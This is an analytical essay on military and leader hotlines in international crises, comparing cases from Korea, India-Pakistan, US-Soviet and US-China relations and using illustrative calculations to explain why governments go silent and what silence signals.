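One route was still open, between the North Korean army and the UN Command, the American-led headquarters that oversees the 1953 armistice on the southern side. *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the Command said at the end of September that it would take up the mines through the armistice's procedures. It was then in contact with the North to arrange talks on the explosions and the position of the border line. Those efforts stalled after Seoul publicly demanded an apology, according to several informed sources cited in *Seoul’s demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks* (Kim, 2026).

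In 2001 Beijing demanded an apology while it kept Washington waiting. In this case the injured side was asking for talks, and its own public demand got in the way of them. Kim's sources may be exaggerating the effect, since a government that denies laying mines has little to discuss about them anyway. Politics has also disrupted the UN Command's line, which the North ignored from 2013 to 2018. But its survival after 2023 is striking, given that it reaches the same army across the same border.

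### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have one hotline between their foreign ministries and another between the generals who direct their military operations. Miller notes that some observers consider the foreign ministries' hotline moribund. The generals' hotline dates from after the 1971 war. The generals or their staff speak on it every week, usually about incidents along the line that divides Kashmir, and in February 2021 the two generals used it to renew a ceasefire there.

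On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally launched a cruise missile. It carried no warhead, but it flew more than 100 kilometres over Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Both rivals had nuclear weapons, and only India knew that the launch was a mistake. The American working paper of 1962 had warned about almost exactly this kind of event.

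India did not use the military hotline to tell Pakistan about the accidental missile launch, according to press reports at the time. Pakistan's military described the crash publicly on 10 March, and India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That explanation was incomplete: in August, after an inquiry, the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

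India and Pakistan had agreed in 2005 to notify each other before ballistic missile tests. That agreement did not help here, because this was a cruise missile and it was fired by accident. The hotline could have carried a message within minutes. Pakistan did not retaliate, and its restraint did more to contain the accident than any communication from India.

The same line had a mixed record in the fighting of May 2025. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan in response to an attack that killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India's director of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that his side had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart that day to explain the strikes, but that the Pakistanis had brusquely refused to talk. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director called him, and they agreed to stop all firing at five o'clock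 Indian time, less than two hours later.

The generals, the telephone and the rules were the same for both calls. On 7 May Pakistan had just been hit and intended to hit back, so an Indian explanation was of little use to it. By the second call, three days later, Pakistan had struck India. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, believes Pakistan asked for a ceasefire because it thought its strikes had worked, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026).

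In that article, Chauhan also says that India let the Pakistanis wait because it wanted to achieve its military objectives first and had more waves of strikes planned. In Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026), he says a key principle of the operation was that India should deliver the last strike. If he is right, India delayed its answer to improve its position, and the line still ended the fighting.

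How much credit the line deserves is disputed. President Trump has repeatedly claimed credit for the ceasefire, as Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026) notes, while India insists that the two militaries settled it directly. Miller describes earlier American involvement, with frantic diplomacy during the fighting at Kargil in 1999 and a central role in defusing the crisis of 2002. The generals may have been confirming on 10 May what others had helped arrange, but they were the ones who could set a time and order their forces to respect it.

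*Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reports that serving officials from both countries have since joined unofficial talks on crisis communication, held in Colombo in June 2026. After a shooting on the border that October, each government summoned the other's top diplomat. Pakistan said that Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians, and India said that the people involved had crossed illegally (CNA, 2026, *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident*). The summonses were public protests, and they do not show whether the generals also spoke.

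### Washington and Moscow

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their 1963 hotline in June 1967, when they backed opposite sides in Israel's war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Neither leader had used it during the weeks of rising tension before the war, but once the fighting began they exchanged 20 messages in less than a week. President Lyndon Johnson used some of them to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help it. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* also mentions American messages about the fleet's manoeuvres.

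The hotline's designers had messages like that explanation of the aircraft in mind. But Kosygin also used the link to send his threat of 10 June, and Johnson answered by moving the fleet closer to Syria. Historians whom Miller cites found that the leaders took no account of an important meeting between diplomats, because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. The link held throughout the war, in that both leaders kept reading and replying, but the danger ended at least partly because Israel completed its advance.

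The National Interest reports that the hotline mattered again during the Middle East war of October 1973 but gives no details. The most alarming Soviet message of that war went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington instead. On 24 October he delivered a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, warning that the Soviet Union might send forces to the region on its own. The Americans put their forces on a higher alert worldwide before they replied. Leaders with a hotline evidently do not always use it, even for their most urgent messages.

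The deconfliction line in Syria worked at a much lower level, between American and Russian air operations centres. In April 2017 the Americans used it to warn the Russians shortly before they fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Moscow suspended the agreement behind the line in protest, but it was back in force about a month later. In June an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, and Moscow announced a second suspension. The next day the most senior American officer, General Joseph Dunford, said that the two operations centres were still in contact.

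Russian officers had good reason to keep talking whatever their foreign ministry announced, because their own pilots shared the sky with the Americans and would have been in danger if the calls had stopped. By keeping the calls going, Moscow could protest in public without putting those pilots at greater risk.

Officers did not always give reliable information on the line. In February 2018 American officers called to ask about a force advancing on American troops' position in eastern Syria. The Russians said it wasn't theirs. American aircraft then attacked the force and killed many of its members, including Russian mercenaries. The Russian officers may have been lying or may not have known. Their answer still let both militaries treat the battle as something other than a fight between the United States and Russia.

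A line set up during the war in Ukraine was less active. In the first weeks after the invasion of February 2022, Russia's defence minister and its top general declined calls from their American counterparts. On 1 March the two militaries opened a new line between the American headquarters for Europe, in Germany, and the Russian defence ministry. They tested it regularly, but American officials said that by late November they had used it only once for anything else, to express concern about Russian operations near important infrastructure in Ukraine.

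Earlier that month a missile had killed two people in Poland, a NATO member, and for some hours nobody could be sure who had fired it. The Americans did not use the new line while NATO was trying to work out whether Russia was responsible. General Milley's staff tried to telephone his Russian counterpart but could not reach him.

### What the lines that held had in common

The table compares the lines on the features that might explain their records. The judgements about fear of war are rough.

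| Line | Level | Routine traffic | Purpose | Fear of immediate war | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan-China defence hotline | Ministers and senior officials | None known | Building trust and preventing clashes | Low | One known call, in May 2023 |
| Inter-Korean lines | Liaison officials and military officers | Calls twice a day | Broad, from border safety to political talks | Low when the North cut them | Unanswered since April 2023 |
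| UN Command and North Korean army | Military officers | Regular checks | Armistice matters | Some, in 2026 | In contact in autumn 2026 |
| India-Pakistan military operations line | Generals | Weekly calls | Border incidents and ceasefires | Low in March 2022, high in May 2025 | Unused in 2022; refused, then used to end fighting in 2025 |
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Leaders | Tests | Emergencies | High in 1967 | 20 messages in 1967 |
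| Syria deconfliction line | Air operations officers | Several calls a day | Keeping aircraft apart | Constant risk to pilots | Remained active through a declared suspension |
| Ukraine line | Military headquarters | Tests | Preventing military incidents | Some | One known use by November 2022 |

Whether the person who answers can settle the subject of the call seems to matter more than rank. The line that held in 1967 joined two leaders, and the one that held in Syria joined colonels. The inter-Korean lines were also run by fairly junior people, but those lines no longer work. An air operations officer can move an aircraft, and the two generals in May 2025 could order a halt to the firing. By the Japanese account, a Chinese duty officer can do little except ask Beijing.

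Routine calls keep the equipment working and the staff in practice, but they don't guarantee that a rival will keep the line open or use it in an incident. The Korean lines had a call every morning and every afternoon, and the North still abandoned them several times. India and Pakistan were talking weekly in 2022, but India didn't call about its missile. Calls that only check that the line works, like the Korean ones, are easy to stop. In Syria, though, both sides needed the information in each call that day.

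A narrow purpose probably helps a channel survive. The Syrian line dealt with aircraft and the UN Command's line deals with the armistice, and both continued after broader contacts broke down. Officers who discuss only flight paths concede nothing about the war. The inter-Korean lines also carried political business, so cutting them was a way to reject the whole relationship. But the Ukraine line was narrow too, and it carried hardly any messages. A narrow purpose may make a line less likely to be cut without giving anyone a reason to use it.

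Fear of war is the explanation that best fits the cases where channels held. Johnson and Kosygin wrote to each other when their countries might have been dragged into a war, and India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, agreed to stop shooting on the fourth day of their conflict. Fear of war also fits Milley's reassurance to a worried Chinese military in 2020. But fear only helps when it comes with a wish to stop. Pakistan had good reason to fear escalation on 7 May 2025, but it turned away India's call because it had not yet struck back.

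This is discouraging for anyone who wants a channel for accidents, because an explanation helps most when it comes early, before either side is frightened enough to want it. There was no war scare to prompt India to call in March 2022, nor was there one in the 2024 incidents involving the Japanese destroyer and the Chinese aircraft.

Russia, North Korea and Pakistan have all refused calls, and India failed to make one when it was plainly at fault, so some of the criticism of China also applies to other states. China is unusual in that it agrees to a hotline and keeps the equipment in place, but appears to treat an urgent call as a request for an appointment. Japan's experience suggests that China does this to others besides the Americans.

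### A record that favours failures

Seven lines are too few to separate one cause from another, and the public record of them is uneven, as Miller warns about the Washington-Moscow hotline. Historians can read the 1967 messages because the American government declassified them. Many other exchanges, on this and other lines, may have eased tensions without leaving any public trace.

Failed calls are much more likely to become public than successful ones. An official who cannot get through often complains to a reporter, as the Japanese officials did. Officials who have just settled an awkward incident usually have reasons to keep quiet, especially if one of them admitted a mistake. Tokyo would not publicly confirm the Suzutsuki's intrusion, and it refused to say when Beijing had explained the aircraft incident. If either explanation had gone over the hotline, the public might never have learned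 of it.

Japan's policy on its hotline with China makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the line is being used. The government has disclosed no use since the ministers' call of May 2023, citing consideration for relations with China, according to Jiji Press. The claim that nobody has used it since then comes from anonymous officials, who could be wrong or could be trying to put pressure on Beijing. The number of annual meetings under the wider arrangement is public, but it is low, with only three held in the seven years to December 2025.

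Most of the accounts also come from only one side. Americans describe Russian refusals, and Ghai describes a Pakistani one. The other governments have seldom given their own version in detail, so it is hard to know what they thought they were being asked. When a success does become public, more than one party claims credit for it, as Trump and the Indian military both do for May 2025.

The bias makes it impossible to say how often hotlines work. Some failures are still clear, because both sides acknowledge them or because events made them obvious, such as India's two days of silence about its missile. It is uncertain even how often the Japanese line has been used. After the radar incident, Tomomi Inada, a former defence minister from the governing party, told reporters that the government needed to explain how much the arrangement had been used.

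## Why do governments go silent?

Governments that leave a call unanswered seldom explain why in any detail, so outsiders have to infer the reason from their actions. A government may be unable to speak yet, because its leaders don't know what happened or its officials don't have permission to talk. Otherwise, it could answer but prefers not to.

### Waiting for facts and for permission

Leaders often know less than the caller assumes. After the EP-3 collision, officials in Beijing had five conflicting reports from Hainan, and anything they told the Americans that day might have turned out to be false. The 2023 balloon incident may have begun similarly. *A Crisis in Communication* (Kevin Chen, 2023) recounts that senior American diplomats asked about the balloon while it was still drifting over the United States and at first heard nothing. Beijing then released information slowly, apparently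 because it did not think the balloon was a big issue.

A duty officer who knows nothing about an incident can still answer the phone and promise to find out. According to Sedney, Chinese staff on the DTL promised this but never called back. Most outside experts attribute this to a lack of permission.

A message takes a long route through the Chinese government. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, described it to Mishra (2024) in *China*, an interview for a think tank's project on hotlines. Messages on the defence hotlines reportedly go first to a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. The directorate decides which military organisation should receive them, such as the headquarters of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or the office that deals with foreign militaries.

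Officials then need approval at each of four stages, which the Jamestown Foundation lists as notification, agreement to discuss, scheduling and the discussion itself. The Pentagon usually asks for China's defence minister, who can't do much to speed this up. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the commission that commands the armed forces, and his job was largely military diplomacy.

The slowest step is probably agreeing on what to say. In *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (2022), Lyle Morris, who worked on China at the Pentagon, and Kyle Marcrum, an American colonel, write that civilian party leaders have to vet and approve talking points before the PLA can communicate with a foreign military during a crisis.

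An official who speaks too early also runs a personal risk. Freeman and McFarland write that lower-level officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. Victor Cha, an Asia specialist at CSIS, told The Christian Science Monitor that people in the Chinese system try above all to avoid blame for a mistake, and that nobody wants to carry bad news to the top. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* found that local officials seemed to habitually underreport bad news because they feared economic losses or criticism from above. If military officers behave the same way, their leaders may learn late what happened.

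Passey (2024) makes the most extreme version of this argument in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won’t Stop A War*. He writes that "no one will ever answer the phone" without the party's authorisation, and concludes that China's political structure makes the channels meaningless.

China does sometimes answer, and some of its hotlines bypass the usual procedures. General Li Zuocheng spoke with Milley, his US counterpart, in October 2020 and again in January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Chen reports that the second call lasted more than an hour. On China's disputed border with India, brigade and battalion commanders have hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Zhao told Mishra that the Americans can also use a space hotline to warn their Chinese counterparts of satellite collisions directly, without going through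 the foreign ministry or an embassy.

Party leaders have given permission in advance where they wanted quick answers. They could have done the same for the DTL, but the agreement allows 48 hours or more. A duty officer may be unable to answer during an incident, but that is because someone senior decided years earlier not to give him permission.

### Delays in Washington

US officials would also have to consult others if a Chinese general called the Pentagon in a crisis. Morris and Marcrum think the US government is badly equipped to coordinate a quick response to a crisis with China. The National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, is the natural body to do this, but Morris and Marcrum doubt it has enough people to coordinate the Pacific command, the defence secretary's office, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing. They recommend a defined chain of command,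 with named contacts, that officials can rehearse.

Consultation in Washington usually delays decisions more than conversations. In 2001, Prueher could meet Zhou without Powell's approval, but he needed it before he could stop arguing about blame. Freeman and McFarland say more Americans further down the chain of command may have the power to make decisions in real time.

Talking early also has risks. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar, argues in USIP's *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* that Bush's strongly worded public statement and the deployment of three American destroyers aggravated the 2001 crisis, as did China's delay in releasing the crew. A government that waits for the facts is at least less likely to have to retract its first account.

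Washington and Beijing are difficult to compare fairly, because Washington made the call in nearly all the known cases. There is no good evidence of how quickly the Pentagon would answer if a Chinese minister called to explain the death of an American pilot.

### Reasons to refuse a call

A government may refuse a call simply to punish the caller. Because Washington constantly says it wants military talks, Beijing can punish it by suspending them, which does Beijing little harm and is easy to reverse. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China in 2023 of closing and reopening channels to show displeasure or approval, according to Fortune. China also suspended a year-old high-level hotline with Taiwan in 2016, after a president less enthusiastic about unification took office there, Zhao told Mishra. In 2023 it left calls from the Philippines unanswered, which the Jamestown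 Foundation reads as a deliberate signal.

Delay can also improve a government's bargaining position. A government that holds a foreign crew loses little by waiting, while the other government faces pressure from families and reporters to bring the crew home. Chauhan's story of keeping Pakistan waiting in May 2025 is similar, except that the pressure came from air strikes rather than a captive crew. Morris and Marcrum believe that Beijing stalls until its leverage is greatest.

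Wang Xue, a Chinese scholar at Nanjing University quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". Wang adds that the purpose is to prevent accidental escalation. This makes sense if a show of resolve causes the other side to back off, but it is dangerous if the other side is waiting to hear whether the incident was an attack.

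Some writers treat escalation as useful. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses an essay by Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, who holds that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". He and Zhang Tuosheng, a well-known Chinese writer on crisis management, both count the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995-96 as a success. China fired test missiles into the sea some 56 kilometres from Taiwan's two main commercial ports, and in Zhang's view Washington better understood afterwards how sensitive the issue was. Someone who draws that lesson has no reason to welcome a call that would calm the crisis on its first day.

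Silence also lets a government delay admitting fault. An official who answers has to say something about what happened, and the caller can use it against the government. A government that knows it is to blame can admit this, lie or say nothing, and it may well say nothing until it learns what evidence the other side has. India's two days of silence about its missile fit this motive, although the air force may also have needed time to find out what its crew had done.

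The injured side also worries that answering a call would concede too much. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Chen writes that taking a call might look like losing the initiative or giving in too early. Jiang may have thought this way in 1999, when Clinton was calling to apologise. If Jiang had answered, he would have had to accept or reject the apology on the spot.

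Leaders also have to think about their public and their colleagues. A president who talks to a foreign leader the day after that leader's forces have killed his citizens may look weak, and he is safer waiting until he has a concession to show. Unlike a duty officer, who stays quiet because he lacks authority, a president has the authority to talk but would have to answer for using it. This motive is very hard to document because leaders don't admit to it. Japan refused to confirm publicly what it had told China privately about its destroyer, which suggests that China is not the only country whose leaders have such worries.

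A government can even gain from being impossible to reach. Schelling explained why with a story, retold in the online essay *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, about two men who parachute into unfamiliar mountains and have to find each other. Each has a map and a radio but knows only his own position. If both radios worked, they would agree on a convenient meeting point. But one man's radio can send and not receive; in the essay's version, he broke it on purpose. He announces which hill he is on and stays there. The other man has to climb all the way to him because he cannot propose another place.

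Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls this "the power that resides in 'weakness'". He also tried a related puzzle on a small number of people. Two players win only if they choose the same letter, and each prefers a different one. One player knows both lists of prizes, while the other knows only his own. The informed players mostly chose the letter that the uninformed player preferred, since it was the only one on which both could expect to agree.

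A government that announces its demands and then refuses calls is trying something similar. The other side cannot offer to meet only some of the demands if nobody will listen. On 10 May 1999 the Chinese foreign minister presented four demands while Jiang was still refusing to speak to Clinton. In 2001 Jiang left for Latin America while China's demand for an apology was still unmet.

The tactic has limits that the parachutist didn't face. Washington knew that Jiang could answer the telephone whenever he liked. Beijing also left Zhou to negotiate, so the Americans could still bargain, and the letter that Prueher signed fell short of the apology and reparations that Zhou had first demanded. If both governments broadcast their demands and neither listens, they won't reach an agreement.

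### What Chinese officers read about communication

Morris and Marcrum base much of their case on the 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior PLA officers. They quote a passage on "the art of communication" that advises officers to be open about what is necessary without revealing everything, and to plan carefully how and when they release information. Morris and Marcrum infer that the PLA may avoid talking to a foreign military for fear of giving away its intentions. In their view, the PLA treats crisis communication as part of a wider campaign to stall, manipulate and perhaps coerce.

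The passage reads differently in context, because in the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020) it comes straight after advice to keep talking: "Unless extreme circumstances occur, communication channels should generally not be cut off". The chapter adds that effective communication matters more as the danger grows. Elsewhere it recommends discussing hotlines with potential opponents in peacetime and making a first decision as early as possible. It also warns officers against mistaking an isolated incident for a deliberate plan, the same mistake that the American officials feared in 1962.

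By this standard, cancelling three military dialogues in August 2022 was poor practice, unless China's leaders regarded Pelosi's visit as an extreme circumstance.

One of the harsher lines in the American reading depends on translation. Morris and Marcrum translate the chapter as urging the use of "military coercion methods", while the translation published by CSIS has "military deterrence". The Chinese word is *weishe*, which Morris and Marcrum translate as "deterrence" in the next sentence. The passage is still forceful in both versions, since both go on to recommend limited combat if deterrence fails.

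Morris and Marcrum make a stronger case about the chapter's general approach to crises, which is that officers should look for ways to benefit from them. This is because a crisis can provide a reason to carry out military plans that have long lacked one, shift political pressure, and raise morale at home. As an example, the PLA National Defense University cites the American decision to station troops in Central Asia and the Middle East after the attacks of September 2001. David Santoro, an American specialist on deterrence writing in Asia Times, notes that the textbook calls crisis handling "the art of compromise" but says the best compromise is found through "fierce gaming".

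Santoro also finds a belief throughout Chinese military writing that a crisis can be controlled by following the right principles. This belief may affect the use of hotlines more than any single passage about communication. An officer who thinks he can adjust the intensity of a confrontation will see less danger in a few days of silence than an American who has studied how much guesswork went into decisions during the Cuban missile crisis.

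A textbook is a poor guide to what leaders will order. According to this one, the military must always serve political needs, so its advice on open channels will not help an officer whose leaders want silence. Civilian scholars call for more hotlines and dialogue, but Joel Wuthnow, one of the three experts in Hsiao and colleagues, doubts that top PLA officers share their views.

### Seatbelts for speeders

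The motives above are reasons to refuse a particular call, but some Chinese strategists also doubt that China should want a reliable channel with the American military at all. International Crisis Group (2022) found that the two governments disagree on whether reducing risk is desirable.

Most encounters between the Chinese and US militaries take place near China. Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, writes in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that, from Beijing's perspective, a code of conduct for these encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders". The code would let Washington manage the risks of operations that Beijing wants it to stop.

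This is an argument about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when protected from its consequences. American commanders may approve more patrols, or send them closer to the Chinese coast, if they expect a phone call to smooth over a collision, and may be more careful if they expect nobody to answer. Michael Green, a former presidential adviser, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous".

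Freeman and McFarland extend Hu's image to hotlines. Hu applied it to rules for encounters, and in the same article he called for new channels between fleets and theatre commands. Rules make a collision less likely, and a hotline makes a collision less likely to lead to fighting. Both make patrols less risky, so the moral hazard argument applies to both.

The Cold War precedent carries less weight in Beijing than in Washington for a related reason. American and Soviet forces met all over the world, and the Stimson Center points out that their agreements covered activities that were roughly balanced between the two sides. The agreements therefore made each side's own operations safer. Hu argues in *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management* (2022) that the military competition between China and the United States is unlike any earlier one between great powers. Wu Riqiang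 of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, says that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of "reassurance and risk reduction" and prefers a high level of secrecy. A weaker military may well think that uncertainty makes the stronger one more restrained.

The disagreement has hindered meetings as well as telephone calls. Zhou (2021) writes in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that for over two decades the Americans wanted technical discussions on how to avoid dangerous encounters, while the Chinese replied that the encounters in Chinese waters should stop. Hu (2022), in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, describes the same dispute over the agenda of the MMCA meetings and says that both sides have become less willing to compromise.

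A calculation with invented numbers shows when the moral hazard argument works. Suppose that a patrol has a 1% chance of causing an incident and that escalation would cost Washington 20,000, in the same units as the value of a patrol. Without a channel, 10% of incidents escalate. With one, 3% do. The expected cost of a patrol is then:

- without a channel, 0.01 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 20
- with a channel, 0.01 × 0.03 × 20,000 = 6

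| Value of the patrol | Net value without a channel | Net value with a channel | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Washington stays at home |
| 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 6 = 24 | The patrol goes ahead with more danger |

Silence deters only patrols worth between 6 and 20. Patrols worth less than 6 would not fly even without it. Patrols worth more than 20 fly anyway, so its only effect on them is to make escalation more than three times as likely.

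On these numbers, silence makes fighting less likely only if it deters more than 70 of every 100 patrols. A single patrol has a 0.1% chance of leading to escalation without a channel and a 0.03% chance with one, so 30 patrols without a channel are as dangerous as 100 with one.

Silence might be worthwhile for Beijing even if it stopped fewer patrols, because Beijing objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the risk of a clash. Suppose each patrol did China 50 units of harm, through the intelligence it collected and the challenge to Chinese claims, and that escalation would do the same 20,000 units of harm as before. A hundred patrols with a channel would then do China 5,600 units of expected harm, as would 80 patrols without one. Silence would benefit China if it stopped more than a fifth of the patrols. A government that disliked the patrols enough could therefore prefer silence even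 though it made war more likely.

All this depends on Washington expecting the silence before it sends the aircraft. Once two planes have collided, refusing a call cannot undo the flight, and it makes that incident more dangerous for China too. The refusal can only discourage later patrols, and for that to work, Beijing has to keep refusing even when answering would help it most.

The speeder analogy also leaves out China's part in causing incidents. Chinese pilots decide how closely to approach an American plane, and a risky approach raises the 1% in the calculation. A Pentagon official counted nearly 300 "coercive and risky" interceptions of American, allied and partner aircraft in two years, according to a report carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. That count comes from an interested party, but Beijing clearly has some control over how often incidents happen, and a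 telephone line that doesn't work does nothing to protect its own pilots.

Not all Chinese critics of American patrols favour silence. Hu would begin with rules for the uncontested high seas, where sovereignty does not get in the way. Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, wants both governments to use their hotlines before and during a crisis, with a shorter lead time. He wants this even though he says China cannot accept the American approach of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management", and he gives Pelosi's visit as an example.

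### Has silence reduced American patrols?

Unanswered calls do not seem to have deterred American surveillance patrols, since Beijing's complaints about them have hardly changed. Army Technology reported that China demanded an end to all surveillance flights near its coast after its fighters intercepted an American U-2 spy plane over the Taiwan Strait, and that the Pentagon refused. In August 2014 Beijing warned Washington to curtail or stop "close surveillance" flights, according to MPR News' *China warns U.S. over surveillance flights* (2014). Six years later, after another U-2 flight, the US Pacific Air Forces said they would go on flying "at the time and tempo of our choosing" (China Daily, 2020).

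By spring 2023, Beijing had kept high-level military communication shut for months, but US military activity in the region continued. Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying* reported that the Pentagon was holding more than 100 exercises a year there and that the Biden administration was committed to more training. In May, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was still protesting about frequent close-in reconnaissance, according to CGTN's *U.S. close-in recon on China poses serious danger to sovereignty* (2023). Hu wrote that November that the two militaries were meeting at sea and in the air more than ten times a day. In December 2025, Zhang described dangerous encounters as still increasing.

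This evidence is not conclusive, because outsiders cannot count the flights that the Pentagon considered and dropped, and patrols might have grown faster if Beijing had answered every call. The number of encounters also depends on how active the Chinese navy and air force are. Still, silence would have to stop a large share of patrols to make either country safer, and there is no public evidence that it has stopped even a small share.

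The American patrols look more like the ones worth 30 in the example. Washington flies them partly to collect intelligence and partly to assert that international law allows them. A government that values this principle has a reason to keep flying when the flights become more dangerous, because stopping would look like giving up the principle.

### What each explanation predicts

Observers can tell the explanations apart, at least roughly, by how long the silence lasts, what reason the government gives and whether it formally suspends anything.

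| Explanation | Length of silence | Stated reason | Formal suspension | Cases that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or permission | Hours to a few days | None, or a promise to call back | No | First day of the EP-3 crisis; surveillance ship, 2009 |
| Punishment | Until relations improve | An offence by the other side | Often | Belgrade, 1999; Pelosi visit, 2022; balloon, 2023 |
| Leverage, including being unreachable | Until the other side gives something | A demand | Not needed | EP-3 after the first days; India's delay on 10 May 2025 |
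| Avoiding fault or blame at home | Until the facts come out or tempers cool | None, or a denial | Not needed | India's missile, 2022 |
| Discouraging patrols | After every patrol incident, even when relations are good | The patrols themselves | Not needed | Possibly the surveillance ship, 2009, and the underwater drone, 2016 |

The wait was about 12 hours in 2001, or 24 according to Morris and Marcrum, and 24 hours in 2009. Those waits are roughly what one would expect while officials look for facts and instructions. The wait of more than six days in 1999 is too long to explain that way. By the third day, the Chinese government had drawn up four demands and suspended several dialogues. If its leaders could agree on those steps, they could also have agreed on whether to take a telephone call.

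A formal suspension is the clearest evidence that a government chose to go silent, because someone with authority has to order it. A public reason, like the one Tan gave for refusing Austin's call about the balloon, is nearly as clear. The motive is harder to identify, because a spokesman who names an offence may be punishing the other side, calming the public at home, or both.

The well-known moral hazard argument does not explain every case. It cannot explain Beijing's silence in 1999, because the embassy bombing was not part of a US practice that silence could discourage. It also fits the balloon incident poorly, because the balloon that strayed was Chinese. The closest to an official statement of the argument is Tan's 2021 remark that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while strengthening its forces in the region. Hotline agreements that allow 48 hours for a reply are also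 consistent with the argument, but slow bureaucracy could explain them equally well.

The need for authorisation doesn't easily explain China's silence on its own, because China has taken some calls that required it. Li needed his leaders' permission in October 2020 and January 2021 as much as Wei did in 2023, yet he took both calls. Chen thinks he took the second largely because Beijing was uncertain where American politics was heading. Zhao told Mishra that China typically prefers private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about further escalation. Approval can apparently come quickly when leaders are frightened.

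The EP-3 crisis probably needs both kinds of explanation, one after the other. On the first day, Chinese officials had conflicting reports and no agreed position. By the time Jiang flew to Latin America on 4 April, they had had three days to sort out the reports, and Beijing had made a public demand and was holding 24 American crew members. His silence after that was most likely a choice, although it would have seemed no different to the officials placing Bush's calls.

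## What does the other side learn from silence?

When Jiang didn't come to the phone in 2001, the Americans had to guess why. A caller starts with some idea of what happened and revises it based on how the other government behaves. Silence should change the caller's mind less if that government often goes silent for harmless reasons.

### The same silence from two different states

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise:

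P(attack | silence) = P(silence | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(silence)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a missile from state B lands in state A. Before A's officials hear anything, they think there is a 20% chance it was an attack and an 80% chance it was an accident. In 1,000 such incidents, there would be 200 attacks and 800 accidents.

Suppose state A calls state B after each of 1,000 incidents, of which 800 are accidents and 200 are attacks. If B is habitually silent, it might not answer after 70% of accidents and 90% of attacks. A would then meet silence after 560 accidents and 180 attacks, so the probability that a silence follows an attack is 180 out of 740, or about 24%. If B normally answers, it might stay silent after only 10% of accidents, but still after 90% of attacks. A would then meet silence after 80 accidents and 180 attacks, and the probability of an attack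 would be 180 out of 260, or about 69%.

| | B is habitually silent | B normally answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silence after an accident | 70% | 10% |
| Silence after an attack | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of attack if B is silent | 24% | 69% |
| Probability of attack if B answers | 8% | 3% |

When a state is habitually silent, its rival learns little from each silence. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in 2023 that he had tried to contact his Chinese counterparts every month for a year and a half without a reply, according to Semafor. He would have learned almost nothing from one more unanswered request during a crisis. Beijing benefits somewhat from this, because its silence causes little alarm. But its rival also stays somewhat suspicious after most accidents, and an answer would have reduced that suspicion.

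If B normally answers, A gets an explanation after 720 of the 800 accidents. After the other 80, A hears nothing and concludes that an attack is more likely than not. If B answered more reliably, such cases would be rarer, but each would be more dangerous. If B stayed silent after only 2% of accidents, its silence would imply a 92% chance of an attack. A government with a reputation for answering therefore can't safely do what Beijing did in 2001 and spend a day sorting out conflicting reports before it picks up the phone.

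People can read too much into silence when states have no regular pattern of using a channel. Miller cites two historians who take Moscow's failure to use the hotline in the weeks before the 1967 war as a sign that it did not want to calm the crisis. That inference seems weak, since Washington did not use the hotline in those weeks either.

### When the line is dead

A caller may also mistake a technical fault for a refusal. If the cable breaks, A learns nothing about whether the missile was an attack. But if A believes that the line always works, it will take the fault for a refusal and raise its estimate of the probability of an attack from 20% to 69%. If A knew that the line was down 30% of the time, it would raise its estimate only to about 39%. A recent test message or a receipt would help A tell a fault from a refusal.

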